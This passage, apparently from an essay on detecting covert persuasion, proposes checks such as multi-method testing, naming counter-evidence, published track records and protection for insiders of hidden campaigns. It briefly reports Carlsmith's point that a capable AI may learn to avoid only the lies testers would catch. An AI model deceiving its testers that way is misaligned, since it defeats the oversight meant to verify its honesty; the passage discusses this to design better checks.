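Carlsmith points out that a capable system may understand what its testers want to see, and that punishing lies in training may teach it to avoid only the lies testers would catch. Good test results are therefore better evidence when they come from several methods, including some that do not rely on the system's statements.

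Speakers can test themselves too by writing down the weaknesses of their own case, as the business students did in the motorcycle lawsuit. A committee could ask every witness to name the best evidence against their position. People who have looked at only one side will struggle to answer, however sincere they are.

Track records help if people see them, but people are less inclined to look up the records of advisers who sound sure. Institutions should therefore publish how often advocates and AI systems have been right, rather than leave each listener to find out. A good record is still not a guarantee, because people who have learned to trust an adviser are easier to mislead.

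Insiders are a campaign's weak point, so institutions should make it safe for them to come forward. Threats of prison, like the one Karen Paget faced, help keep a campaign secret. People who discover that they have been speaking for a hidden sponsor also need to be able to say so without being ruined. If the public treats them as accomplices, they have a strong reason to keep quiet or to persuade themselves that nothing was wrong.

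The same checks should apply to everyone who argues about AI, including companies that want fewer rules and campaigners who want more. A claim can be true even if an AI would benefit from it. Carlsmith thinks sophisticated AI systems may eventually have just claims to political rights. An institution that dismissed every argument for such rights as manipulation could not recognise a sound one.
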